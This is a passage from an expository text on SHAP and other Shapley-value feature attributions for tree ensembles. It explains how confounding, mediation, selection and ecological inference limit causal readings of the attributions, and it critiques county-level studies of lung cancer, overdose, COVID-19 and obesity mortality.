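Other methods can explain the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and co-workers, in an early comparison of six methods on four tasks, found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods, like the three kinds of SHAP value, differ in what they compare an observation with and in how they treat missing features.

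Balfaqih and Arief compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the ensemble's predictions for slightly altered copies of an observation. They replaced each method's five most important features with their average values. This changed the predicted probability of air transport by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's features and 16.3 for LIME's, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Both methods thus found features that the models use, and Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the differences between their six models were real and not produced by the explanation method. However, random features are an easy benchmark because most of the 47 features barely mattered. The test also can't show which method is right about two correlated features.

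Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP with permutation importance on the tumour data, again counting a pair of features as unstable if refitting changed its order in more than 10 percent of comparisons. Under SHAP, 41 percent of pairs were unstable, compared with 91 percent under permutation importance. They attribute the instability in both methods to correlations among the features, because 97 percent of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. But 91 percent of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so chance would produce an overlap nearly as large. The rates at which pairs changed order under the two methods had a correlation of 0.46, which is better evidence of a common cause.

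When two methods give different contributions for the same county, researchers should first check that both explain the same model on the same scale with the same background data. If they do, any remaining difference usually comes from how the methods define a contribution, and the choice between them depends on the research question. A majority vote among methods would be a poor way to choose, since several could share the same unsuitable definition.

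## Deciding what the contributions say about causes

Changing smoking from high to low in the county with high poverty and high smoking lowers the tree's prediction from 100 to 70. Rerunning the model can't show whether the county's recorded death rate would fall if fewer residents smoked, because the tree has learned only which kinds of county have high death rates. Contributions that stay the same over 100 refits don't show this either, since every refit uses the same counties.

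The software's label for marginal SHAP values, "interventional", refers to changing a number in the model's smoking column, not to changing how much people in the county smoke. Janzing and colleagues justified the marginal rule in terms of this kind of intervention on the model's inputs. Gupta and De note that analysts routinely confuse importance for a prediction with evidence about causes.

Under strict conditions the two questions have the same answer. When only smoking is known, the marginal value function sets smoking to one level in every county and averages the predictions. The result is also the average death rate the counties would have at that smoking level, provided that:

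- the model's predictions equal the true average death rate for each combination of features;
- the other features include every common cause of smoking and deaths;
- neither smoking nor deaths affects any of the other features;
- the death rate did not influence which counties entered the data.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that researchers rarely state such assumptions, and that the data satisfy them even more rarely.

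### Confounding

A *confounder* is a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Suppose coal mining adds 40 deaths per 100,000 through dust, a high smoking rate adds 10, and people in mining towns also smoke more.

| Number of counties | Mining | Smoking | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | low | 50 |
| 1 | no | high | 60 |
| 1 | yes | low | 90 |
| 4 | yes | high | 100 |

A model without a mining column predicts a death rate of 58 in low-smoking counties and 92 in high-smoking ones. Smoking's SHAP value in a high-smoking county is 17, and switching smoking to low cuts the prediction by 34, although less smoking would prevent only 10 deaths. The model explains 53 percent of the variance, so its accuracy would not alert a researcher to the error. A full tree that includes the mining column predicts every rate exactly. Smoking's SHAP value falls to 5, mining's is 20, and switching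 smoking to low cuts the prediction by the correct 10.

Measuring the confounder may not be enough, because an ensemble uses a variable only as far as it helps to predict deaths. If a confounder is closely related to smoking but adds little accuracy, the trees may hardly split on it, and the SHAP values for smoking will then include part of the confounder's effect.

### Mediation

A *mediator* lies on the path from a cause to the outcome. Suppose poverty raises deaths only by raising smoking. Then a model is correct if it predicts 50 deaths where smoking is low and 100 where it is high, and it gives poverty a marginal SHAP value of zero, as in the earlier smoking-only example. But four of the five poor counties have high smoking, compared with one of the other five. If poverty causes that gap, ending poverty in the poor counties would lower their average death rate from 90 to 60.

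A model without the smoking column would predict 90 for poor counties and 60 for the others, so high poverty would contribute +15. Neither model is wrong, but to learn the total effect of poverty, the researcher has to leave out the features through which poverty affects mortality. A typical list of "social determinants" includes poverty, insurance, smoking and obesity together, so the more direct causes of death receive some of the contribution that would otherwise go to earlier causes.

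The conditional rule does give poverty some credit here, but it has a different flaw. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. Education also leads to seniority. The marginal rule draws seniority regardless of education. The conditional rule accounts for the effect of education on seniority, but it also changes the distribution of age once education is known, even though education doesn't affect age.

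### Selection

Tiruwa and colleagues' study of overdoses included only counties with at least ten deaths, because the authorities suppress smaller counts. Such a rule can make population appear related to the death rate when it isn't. Suppose counties have either 10,000 or 100,000 residents and either 50 or 150 deaths per 100,000, with all four combinations equally common, so that population is unrelated to the death rate. A small county with the low rate has only 5 deaths and drops out of the data. The remaining small counties average 150 deaths per 100,000 and the large ones 100, so a model that uses only population gives small population a contribution of +33 deaths per 100,000.

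The same distortion can arise inside a model if one of its features is an effect of the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. A healthy person would have a reading of 125, on average, after eating 100 grams. After 40 grams, the same reading means a 47 percent chance of diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get negative contributions when the patient has eaten a lot, although a large breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes.

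In a model of overdose deaths by county, the number of treatment clinics could cause the same problem as blood glucose. Clinics open where many people die and where the state provides money. If two counties have the same number of clinics, the one with more funding probably has fewer deaths, because funding accounts for more of its clinics. High funding then gets a negative contribution even if it saves no lives. In a second synthetic example from Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes but received negative Shapley values once the model also included two measures of blood sugar. Researchers who want to learn about causes should remove features that the outcome affects before fitting the model, however much those features improve its accuracy.

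### From counties to people

A relationship between counties can be causal and still not hold between people. If a share $p$ of a county's residents are immigrants, its death rate is

$$y=p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

where $a$ is the death rate of immigrants and $b$ that of everyone else. If $a$ and $b$ are the same in every county, the rate rises by $a-b$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, and county data reveal the difference between the two groups. But the rates usually differ between counties as well.

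Suppose immigrants tend to settle in industrial counties with polluted air. In a county where immigrants make up 20 percent of residents, their death rate is 40 and other residents' is 50, so the overall rate is 48. In an industrial county where they make up 60 percent, the rates are 70 and 80, so the overall rate is 74. Immigrants have the lower death rate in both counties, yet a model fitted to such counties to predict the overall rate gives a high immigrant share a positive contribution.

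County data can't reveal the mistake because they contain only $y$ and $p$. For the industrial county, a death rate of 74 and an immigrant share of 60 percent are compatible with any immigrant death rate from 0 to 123. The same problem arises when interpreting a county's Hispanic share in a model of lung cancer, which the next section examines. Census tract data have this problem too, on a smaller scale. A study of a county-wide policy, such as a smoking ban, is less vulnerable to it because its conclusion is about counties.

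### Criticisms of the values themselves

Other objections apply even when the researcher only wants to describe the model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both the conditional and the marginal rule have serious faults. Under the conditional rule, an extra copy of a column changes the results. If the ten-county data contained poverty twice, smoking's conditional value would fall from 10.5 to 9 and the two poverty columns would total 14 (7 each) instead of 12.5, though the predictions would stay the same. Their objection to the marginal rule is the familiar one about impossible combinations. If a model includes two features and their product, for example, the rule pairs values of the two features with a product that doesn't match them.

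Both faults affect tree ensembles. The usual remedy is to use the marginal rule, under which a copy of a feature does not change the contributions if the model never uses it, and to remove features computed from others. Removing them makes impossible combinations of feature values rarer but does not eliminate them.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the values answer the questions people have. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, but SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not describe any real case. None of the ten counties, for example, has a prediction of 77, the average. Choosing a comparison group partly solves this, because people do ask questions like "why 100 here and 60 in that county?" Other problems would remain with any value function. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output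 but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### Whether SHAP values reveal how a model behaves

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP values may be no better than guessing at telling whether raising a feature raises the prediction. To prove this, they construct pairs of models. Near the county in question, one model's prediction rises with smoking and the other's falls, but they adjust the models elsewhere until smoking has the same SHAP value in both. A reader who sees only that value cannot tell the models apart. Whatever rule the reader uses, the probability of recognising the first model and the probability of recognising the second add up to at most 1 in the worst case, as with a coin toss.

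Their proof does not cover trees, whose predictions change in steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) does. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other observations that the prediction alone leaves possible. For trees of unlimited depth, marginal SHAP values are never informative. They depend on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for points that share at least one exact feature value with the county. A deep enough tree can match these predictions with tiny leaves and still predict anything for a finite set of other counties. The result holds even for models without interactions.

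SHAP values become informative if tree depth is limited, but this result is less useful for an ensemble than for a single shallow tree. Five hundred trees of depth 6 are equivalent to one tree of depth 3,000 at most, so the ensemble's depth is limited, but the proof needs a sample larger than the number of leaves such a tree could have, 2³⁰⁰⁰. Perfectly correlated features can make SHAP values uninformative even in simple models. Günther and colleagues show that this can happen when two features are always equal, because the model can change where there are no data.

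These theorems apply to a reader who has only the SHAP values. Researchers with access to the model can run it instead. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, testing whether a smooth model responds to any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs. Tree models are easier to test because their predictions change only at the cut-offs. If an ensemble splits on smoking at 300 different values, 301 runs show exactly how one county's prediction responds to smoking.

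### Small trees with misleading values

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have collected models in which SHAP values seem plainly wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the ways this can happen, such as when a feature that matters gets a value of zero and one that doesn't gets a larger value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

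One of their examples is a regression tree with two features, here poverty and smoking. With the numbers rescaled to deaths, it predicts 100 for every high-poverty county, 110 for counties with low poverty and high smoking, and 70 for counties where both are low. All four combinations are equally common. For a county where both are high, poverty alone determines the prediction of 100, and changing smoking would not affect it. Yet poverty's SHAP value is 0 and smoking's is 5. The average prediction is 95 across all counties, 100 across those with high poverty, and 105 across those with high smoking. Poverty's SHAP value is therefore ½ × (100 − 95) + ½ × (100 − 105) = 0, and smoking's is ½ × (105 − 95) + ½ × (100 − 100) = 5.

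The arithmetic is right, and the marginal and conditional rules agree because the features are independent, so the example applies fully to regression trees. Critics objected that such trees predict only a few distinct values. In response, *The Explanation Game* (2025) presents a model that can predict infinitely many. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extends the result to smooth regression models.

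The best reply is that Huang and Marques-Silva ask which features are enough to guarantee the prediction, while a SHAP value measures a feature's contribution to the difference between this county's prediction and those of other counties. Poverty gets zero because its contribution averages +10 against counties where both features are low and −10 against counties with low poverty and high smoking. Smoking gets 5 because it matters in low-poverty counties, even though it doesn't matter in this one. Both values are correct, but it would be false to say that poverty played no part in this prediction, so a zero on a waterfall plot needs to be checked by changing the input.

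*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's rule but uses a value function that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, so poverty gets 1 and smoking 0. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared the top five features under the two methods on eleven classification datasets, ranking SHAP values once with their signs and once by absolute size. Across both versions, the average overlap for a dataset ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 with single decision trees and from 0.05 to 0.43 with boosted trees, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the single trees. Low overlap can't show which method is better, because the two measure different things.

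The new scores are less practical for county data because they add up to 1 instead of to a number of deaths. Predictions for counties also rarely match exactly, so the researcher has to choose how large a difference still counts as the same prediction.

### Whether regression coefficients do better

Regression coefficients can be confounded in the same way as SHAP values. In the mining example, a linear regression of deaths on smoking alone gives a coefficient of 34, and the SHAP value of 17 is half of that. Martin and Haufe add that regression also gives nonzero coefficients to features like the breakfast, which are useful only in combination with an effect of the outcome.

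SHAP values differ from regression coefficients in other ways. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the error from omitting a confounder. In the example, the error is mining's effect times the difference in mining between high- and low-smoking counties, 40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 24, which is the whole gap between 34 and 10. Researchers can use the formula to work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. No comparably simple formula exists for the SHAP values of an ensemble. Boosting and limits on tree depth also in effect shrink the coefficients of measured confounders, which ordinary regression doesn't do.

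The biggest difference is in how researchers use the two methods. A researcher estimating the effect of smoking chooses the other variables for that purpose and leaves out the consequences of smoking, whereas one fitting an ensemble usually includes whatever improves the predictions. A regression on the same features as the ensemble would be no better than the SHAP values for estimating the effect, and many published regressions are of this kind.

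### Shapley values with causal assumptions

Several methods build causal knowledge into the value function or the order of the features. *Asymmetric Shapley values*, from Frye and colleagues, keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley values*, from Heskes and colleagues, keep all orders but change the rule to $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, where setting a feature also changes the features it causes. Both require knowing which features come first causally, but not every causal link. The results for the county with high poverty and high smoking in the original ten-county tree depend heavily on which features come first.

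| Assumption | Asymmetric: poverty, smoking | Causal: poverty, smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty causes smoking | 17, 6 | 18.5, 4.5 |
| Smoking causes poverty | 8, 15 | 8, 15 |
| Something else causes both | 12.5, 10.5 | 14, 9 |

The data fit all three assumptions equally well. In the last row, the causal values equal the marginal ones, so the marginal rule gives the correct causal values for the features if none of them causes another. Kumar and colleagues consider the asymmetric method's dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation, but it also makes the causal assumption explicit, so readers can dispute it.

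Both methods still explain the model's prediction, so they can't correct a model that lacks a mining column. They can also assign a contribution to a feature that is an effect of the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M from X and Y. Causal Shapley values give 0.375 to X and 0.125 to Y, although Y cannot cause M. Martin and Haufe also found that causal Shapley values still gave the breakfast a negative contribution.

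*do-Shapley values*, which Jung and co-workers introduced in 2022, replace the prediction with the outcome itself: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$. In the mining example, if mining leads people to smoke more, a mining county with high smoking gets values of 3.5 for smoking and 21.5 for mining. The marginal values were 5 and 20. They differ because mining now also gets credit for the deaths it causes through smoking. The method needs a complete causal graph (a diagram of which variable causes which) and data from which the effect of every subset of features can be calculated. If nobody had measured mining, a correct graph would show that smoking's effect can't be calculated, which is more useful than a wrong answer of 17.

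The original version could need a separate formula and model for each of the $2^K$ subsets of $K$ features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and skip subsets that must give the same result as others. They tested the method's estimates and speed and applied it to two real datasets. The number of subsets to evaluate can still grow exponentially with $K$, and the method assumes the causal graph is known.

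*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal graph from the data and weights each feature by its estimated total effect on the outcome. But the correlation between poverty and smoking is the same whichever causes the other, so determining the direction requires other variables or extra assumptions.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values deal with features that are effects of the outcome. When measuring one feature's importance, they treat the other known features as set by intervention instead of observed. The breakfast then gets a contribution of zero and body mass index a positive one. In 3,000 simulated random linear systems, their rule removed the distortion in one feature's coefficient that arose because a second feature was an effect of the outcome. On real protein measurements with a known graph, one protein's relation to the target was slightly positive by itself, mixed or negative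 in ordinary Shapley values, and slightly positive again in cc-Shapley values. The method needs a causal graph and fits two models for every feature and subset, and its values still measure association. For example, high blood glucose gets credit for predicting diabetes, though it is a consequence of the disease.

For policy questions, *CAS* (2026) treats actions, rather than features, as the players. Each action has a current and a target level, and the values divide the expected change in the outcome from taking all the actions together. If the ten-county tree described true causal effects, lowering both poverty and smoking in the example county would prevent 40 deaths per 100,000, with 25 attributed to lowering poverty and 15 to lowering smoking. The method requires such effects as input.

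A different use of Shapley values is to find the confounders. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, start from a yes-or-no treatment and compare two differences between treated and untreated cases, one adjusted only for the variables in $S$ and one for all variables. The gap is the bias that remains:

$$b_S(x_S)=\delta_S(x_S)-\tau_S(x_S)$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the observed difference among cases with the same $x_S$, and $\tau_S$ is the average treatment effect in the same group. The Shapley values divide the bias of the unadjusted comparison among the variables. In the mining example, with high smoking as the treatment, that bias is 34 − 10 = 24, and all of it is attributed to mining. The method requires that the data contain every confounder, so it can't find a missing one. A variable can also get a value of zero because its biases cancel. The developers report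 informative results on several datasets, using a pretrained model for tabular data to avoid refitting for every subset.

### Estimating one effect

When the question is about one change, such as opening a clinic or expanding health insurance, a method built to estimate effects is the better tool. A *causal forest* estimates how much a treatment changes the outcome for cases with given characteristics. In its common form, the software first predicts both the outcome and the treatment from those characteristics and uses the residuals, which removes the influence of measured confounders. It then grows trees that split where the treatment effect differs, and estimates the effect in each leaf from observations that weren't used to choose the splits. Each estimated effect comes with a confidence interval.

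In the mining example, a causal forest would compare high- and low-smoking counties that are equally likely to have mines and would find an effect of about 10. The method needs pre-treatment measurements of all the confounders, and both treated and untreated cases of each kind. If every mining county had high smoking, no method could separate the effects of smoking and mining without further assumptions. Gupta and De's implementation splits each continuous feature at its median, so a county just above the median smoking rate is treated the same as the heaviest-smoking one.

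Researchers can compute SHAP values for the effects that a causal forest predicts. Brockschmidt and colleagues stress that these values show which characteristics go with a larger or smaller effect, not which ones confound it. Mining adds 40 deaths whether or not smoking is high, so its SHAP value would be about zero even though it causes all the confounding.

If an important confounder is missing from the data, a causal forest is as biased as the other methods. The researcher then needs variation that the confounder does not influence, which a state's increase in its cigarette tax can provide. Comparing the change in deaths in that state with the change in states that kept their tax the same removes any difference between the states that stays constant over time, including mining.

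## Studies of population health

In most published health studies, researchers fit a tree ensemble to every county with usable data, rank the features by their SHAP values and suggest policies for the features at the top, rather than setting out to estimate one effect. Hashtarkhani, White and colleagues (2025) took this approach to lung cancer in *Comparative Evaluation of Explainable Machine Learning Versus Linear Regression*.

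### Lung cancer in US counties

Hashtarkhani and colleagues modeled the annual lung cancer death rate in US counties for 2015 to 2019. The rate was known for 2,820 of the 3,143 counties, with a mean of 65.5 deaths per 100,000 people and a standard deviation of 17.9. The 13 features included smoking, poverty, median home value, education, air pollution, and the shares of Black, Hispanic and older residents. The researchers trained three models on a random 75 percent of the data and tested them on the other 25 percent.

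| Model | $R^2$ | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 41.9% | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| Gradient boosting | 38.5% | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Linear regression | 31.2% | 14.0 | 10.8 |

The forest explains a third more of the variance than linear regression does, but its typical error is only 1.2 deaths smaller. If its predictions are well calibrated, these figures imply that their standard deviation is about 10.9 deaths, less than the forest's typical error of 12.8. In many counties, the SHAP values therefore account for less of the death rate's difference from the average than the model leaves unexplained.

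Smoking ranked first, followed by median home value and the Hispanic share of the population. Air pollution, population density and education were also in the top six. High levels of smoking, pollution and density raised the predicted death rate, while high home values, Hispanic shares and education levels lowered it. The leading features ranked in the same order in the boosted model and the linear regression, so the study's main finding did not depend on using a tree-based model.

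The random forest could also show how predicted mortality changes with each feature. Hashtarkhani and colleagues report that counties with high smoking rates have disproportionately high predicted mortality, but they do not say at what smoking rate the curve steepens. They map the leading features next to the death rates but not the SHAP values, so a county health officer can't find out how much smoking contributes to the prediction for their county.

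### The study and the reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items that any study using such values should report. The lung cancer study came out before this checklist, which is not an agreed standard, but the checklist is still a convenient way to see what the study does not report.

| Item | Reported in the lung cancer study? |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output it explains | Mostly, but without the forest's final settings |
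| 2. Features and how the plots display them | Mostly, with units and sources |
| 3. Baseline or background data | No |
| 4. Value function | No |
| 5. Algorithm or sampling design | No |
| 6. Axioms that the values satisfy | No |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No |
| 8. Check with a randomised model or randomised data | No |
| 9. Test of faithfulness or stability | Partly, because three models gave the same leading features |
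| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Partly, but without correlated features |

Items 3 and 4 matter most here. Hashtarkhani and colleagues may well have used the simplest call to the SHAP package, which gives path-dependent values, but readers can't tell. A sentence such as "we computed marginal SHAP values with all 2,115 training counties as background" would have made the method clear.

On item 2, the article ranks the features by their "mean SHAP values", which presumably means the mean absolute values.

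The checklist includes a short, one-paragraph example for a boosted model of credit risk. It lists the marginal rule, a background of 1,000 training rows, the exact algorithm and a warning that two features have a correlation of 0.71. Most checklist items take only a few words to report for tree ensembles.

The checklist omits the model's accuracy on held-out data, how the researchers split the data and how the features were measured. A study could therefore report all ten items in full even if its model predicts badly.

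The lung cancer study split counties into training and test sets at random, not by location. Its maps show a large cluster of high death rates in the mid-eastern counties and low rates in the west, so most test counties probably had similar neighbours in the training data. The forest would probably explain less than 41.9 percent of the variance in a region left out of the training data.

Hashtarkhani and colleagues also filled in missing values with the average of the 20 nearest counties. They say they did this for the outcome as well as the features, but do not state whether the models used any filled-in death rates. If they filled in the values before splitting the data, some information also passed from test counties to training counties.

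### Smoking rates that come from a model

The smoking rates, the study's most important feature, are estimated rather than measured directly. They come from PLACES, a dataset from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Tiruwa and colleagues also used and describe as modelled estimates. The underlying telephone survey reaches too few people in most counties to calculate a rate for each one, so the CDC models the survey answers using respondents' age, sex, race or ethnicity and education, along with local poverty and an adjustment for each county and state. It then applies the model to each county's population.

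This makes it harder to separate smoking from the other features. Suppose an agency estimated smoking in the ten invented counties from poverty alone. The five poor counties would all get the same high rate, and the smoking column would be a copy of the poverty column. A forest would predict 94 deaths for poor counties and 60 for the others. For a poor county, SHAP would divide the 17 deaths above the baseline about equally between poverty and smoking. Smoking would therefore contribute about 8.5 deaths, although its column contained no information beyond poverty.

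The real estimates are better than this because they use people's answers about smoking. But where a county has few or no respondents, its estimate depends mostly on its demographic profile. In the lung cancer model, part of smoking's contribution may therefore belong to education, poverty or ethnicity, which are also features of the model.

Different methods can give noticeably different estimates. *Evaluation of A Spatial Microsimulation Framework for Small-Area Estimation* (2025) compared PLACES with its own estimates for New York counties in 2021. For smoking, the two sets had a correlation of almost 0.9 and differed by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points on average, depending on the version. For obesity, the correlation was about 0.7 and the average difference was about 4 points. The standard deviation of obesity rates across Tiruwa and colleagues' 975 counties is 4.9 points, so the difference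 between methods can be almost as large as the typical variation between counties.

The CDC advises against using PLACES to evaluate local programmes, because its model cannot detect their effects. A county that had halved its smoking rate through a campaign could still have a high smoking estimate, and its SHAP value for smoking would stay high too.

Sometimes the outcome is also an estimate. *The geography of American longevity* (Niazi, 2026) used regression to study life expectancy in 3,110 counties, with modelled figures for life expectancy, smoking and obesity. If an agency used income or education to estimate an outcome, a model that finds them to be important predictors is partly recovering the agency's formula. Researchers should check how each column was produced before interpreting the SHAP values.

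The lung cancer study pairs deaths in 2015 to 2019 with smoking in 2019, although lung cancer usually develops over decades. Hashtarkhani and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that environmental and socioeconomic conditions are stable over short periods. But the relevant period is long, and some people who died had lived in other counties during that time.

### A "protective" Hispanic population

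Hashtarkhani and colleagues write that their analysis suggests "protective effects" of a larger Hispanic population, but the SHAP values show only that the forest predicts fewer lung cancer deaths in counties with a high Hispanic share.

One possible reason is that Hispanic residents themselves die of lung cancer less often. National death records do show a lower rate among Hispanic Americans, who smoke less, which largely explains the difference. But the county data could not have shown this difference, since they contain only each county's overall rate.

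Another possible reason is age. The article does not mention adjusting the death rates for age, and the mean of 65.5 is far above the national age-adjusted rate, which was under 45 in those years. If the rates are unadjusted, younger counties have lower lung cancer death rates because of age alone, and Hispanic Americans are younger on average. The model does include the share of residents aged 65 and older, but this share would be the same for a county of 30-year-olds and a county of 60-year-olds.

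Location is a third possibility. The study's maps show large Hispanic populations in areas with low lung cancer mortality, and many of these areas differ from the mid-eastern counties in industry, radon and smoking history. Hashtarkhani and colleagues list radon and workplace exposures among the causes they could not include. They warn about the ecological fallacy in their discussion, but the word "protective" appears in the article's opening summary. It would have been accurate to write that the model predicts lower mortality in counties with larger Hispanic populations.

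County patterns in overdose deaths can differ greatly from individual ones. Guo, Liu and Noor-E-Alam (2026), in *Modeling Drug Overdose Mortality Levels Using Social Vulnerability Indicators in U.S. Counties*, found that a larger minority population lowered predicted overdose mortality in all three periods they studied, the last of them 2020–2021. Yet the overdose death rate of Black Americans had overtaken that of white Americans in 2019. These findings are compatible because the minority share also counts Hispanic and Asian residents and because overdose rates vary by region. Interpreting the county result as evidence of a protective effect would therefore have been badly wrong for Black Americans.

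### Overdose deaths

Guo and colleagues studied the Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks counties from 0 to 1 on census indicators grouped into four themes: socioeconomic status, household characteristics, minority status, and housing and transport. Federal and state agencies already use it to allocate resources. Guo and colleagues modeled the logarithm of the overdose death rate in about 3,130 counties for each of three two-year periods from 2016 to 2021. They selected XGBoost over a random forest and linear regression, and computed SHAP values for the test counties.

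Socioeconomic vulnerability raised the predicted death rate, and disability and unemployment were among the strongest single indicators. Minority status lowered the predicted rate, so the total of the four themes' contributions was 34 to 36 percent smaller when their signs were kept than when they were ignored. The index as a whole can therefore contribute little to a county's prediction because two large contributions offset each other.

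Guo and colleagues also estimated how mortality changes with the overall index. They predicted both the index and the death rate from other county characteristics and compared the residuals, much as a causal forest does. Adjusted mortality rose through the middle of the index and fell among the most vulnerable counties, and a test rejected a linear relationship in every period. A regression with one coefficient for the index would have missed the decline. The SHAP values probably explain the decline, since many of the highest-ranked counties have large minority populations.

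The study's main weakness is its outcome measure. Many counties have too few overdose deaths for a stable rate, so Guo and colleagues used estimates from a statistical model that also uses data from nearby places and other years. This smoothing makes neighbouring counties more alike, so when counties are split randomly into training and test sets, the test counties are easier to predict. It also makes the extremely small p-values for the curve hard to take literally.

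Tiruwa and colleagues instead used recorded deaths, which meant dropping every county with fewer than ten deaths. Their boosted model of 975 counties had an $R^2$ of 0.457, compared with 0.421 for a random forest and 0.376 for linear regression. The scores varied between folds by 0.049 for the boosted model and 0.089 for the regression. Disability was again the top feature, so the finding holds for both outcome measures. The direction of cause is still unclear, since injuries and chronic pain can lead to opioid use and addiction can lead to disability.

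Hypertension ranked second, which is odd for a model of fentanyl deaths. It is one of nine features from PLACES, all based largely on the same survey and the same kind of demographic model. Hypertension may rank so high only because it best captures a mixture of age, race and poverty.

Two of the study's policy conclusions do not come from the SHAP values. One is that treatment should expand in "treatment deserts", counties without a psychiatrist. Overdose mortality was 53 percent higher in these counties, but this is a raw comparison, and 80 percent of them also belonged to the more disadvantaged of two clusters.

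The other claim is that 143 "silent risk" counties, with high disadvantage but below-median mortality, need early prevention. On average, 42 percent of their residents belonged to minorities, compared with 29 percent in the counties with low disadvantage and low mortality. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such counties may have fewer overdose deaths for lasting reasons, not because the crisis has yet to reach them. Checking whether their death rates rose after 2022 would test this.

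### COVID-19 in three periods

A feature's contributions can change sign over time. Bhuiyan, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *The Disproportionate Impact of COVID-19 among Undocumented Immigrants and Racial Minorities*, fitted separate tree ensembles to US county data for the first wave, the second wave and the vaccination period. A larger Black population raised the predicted prevalence of infection in the first wave, lowered it in the second and raised it again in the vaccination period.

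This could happen without a reversal in Black Americans' individual risk. The models' features described residents' age, race, households and illnesses but not the county's location. According to the study's hot spot maps, the virus was concentrated on the East Coast in May 2020 and had spread across the whole country by mid-November. Once it reached counties with few Black residents, the race features probably reflected this geographic change.

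The reversal became visible because Bhuiyan and colleagues split the data by time, and three linear regressions, one per period, could have shown it too. They warn in their discussion that "a causal or individual-level interpretation should not be made". But in their methods section they call features with large SHAP values "significant", although a SHAP value is not a statistical test.

*Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development* (2026), a newer study of excess deaths around the world, reports accuracy more fully. Its boosted model explained a median of 49.7 percent of the variance, with an interquartile range of 10.9 points. Socioeconomic, pandemic and epidemiological features each explained 30 to 35 percent when used alone. If the three groups carried separate information, together they would explain at least 90 percent rather than about half, so much of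 their information overlaps. The importance of any one group therefore depends on how the value function divides the overlap.

### Respiratory cancer in Italian provinces

Romano, Novielli and colleagues (2024), in *Air pollution and mortality for cancer of the respiratory system in Italy*, used a spatial test in which they grouped Italy's provinces into ten clusters of neighbours and predicted each cluster from the other nine. The random forest's $R^2$ was 0.28, lower than with random folds. They take this as evidence that random folds overstated the model's accuracy.

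The five features with the largest SHAP values were the variability of nitric oxide, average ozone, average nitrogen dioxide, temperature and income. Predicted mortality was higher where ozone was low. Romano and colleagues call this association spurious, because ozone tends to be high in rural areas and low where nitrogen dioxide is high. Higher income was also associated with higher mortality, which they interpret as a sign of economic activity in the province. These interpretations are sensible, but they rely on knowledge of air chemistry and Italian geography, not on the SHAP values. The abstract still presents the ranking as a guide to which risk factors to reduce first, although taking the SHAP results literally would mean increasing ozone.

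The forest had 34 features for roughly a hundred provinces, and none of them measured smoking, which the article names as a primary risk factor. If people in richer, more polluted provinces smoked more in earlier decades, the forest would attribute the effect of smoking to pollution and income. Life expectancy was one of the inputs, although cancer deaths shorten it. The pollution figures are also model estimates, taken as the median of 11 air quality models. The study names the ten provinces with the highest recorded mortality, including Naples and Rome, but does not give the feature contributions for any of them.

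### Obesity and life expectancy

*Spatiotemporal prediction of obesity rates and model interpretability analysis* (2025) gives a separate SHAP ranking for each of ten US states. The rankings differ, but the recent average of the obesity rate, its latest change and its previous value consistently have the highest SHAP values. These features are useful for forecasting because next year's obesity rate will be close to this year's. They do not explain why one state has more obesity than another, since past rates already include the effects of diet, income and other factors.

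Past values of the outcome can also enter a model unnoticed. *Estimating Life Expectancy in the U.S.* (2026) used five features to predict life expectancy from 2003 to 2019, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 on the test data. The paper acknowledges that the same counties appear in both the training and test data, in different years, and that life expectancy changes little from year to year. It recommends training on some counties in the early years and testing on different counties in the later ones. Until someone does this, the high $R^2$ only weakly supports reading the pollutants' contributions as reasons for a short life expectancy.

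### Premature mortality without SHAP values

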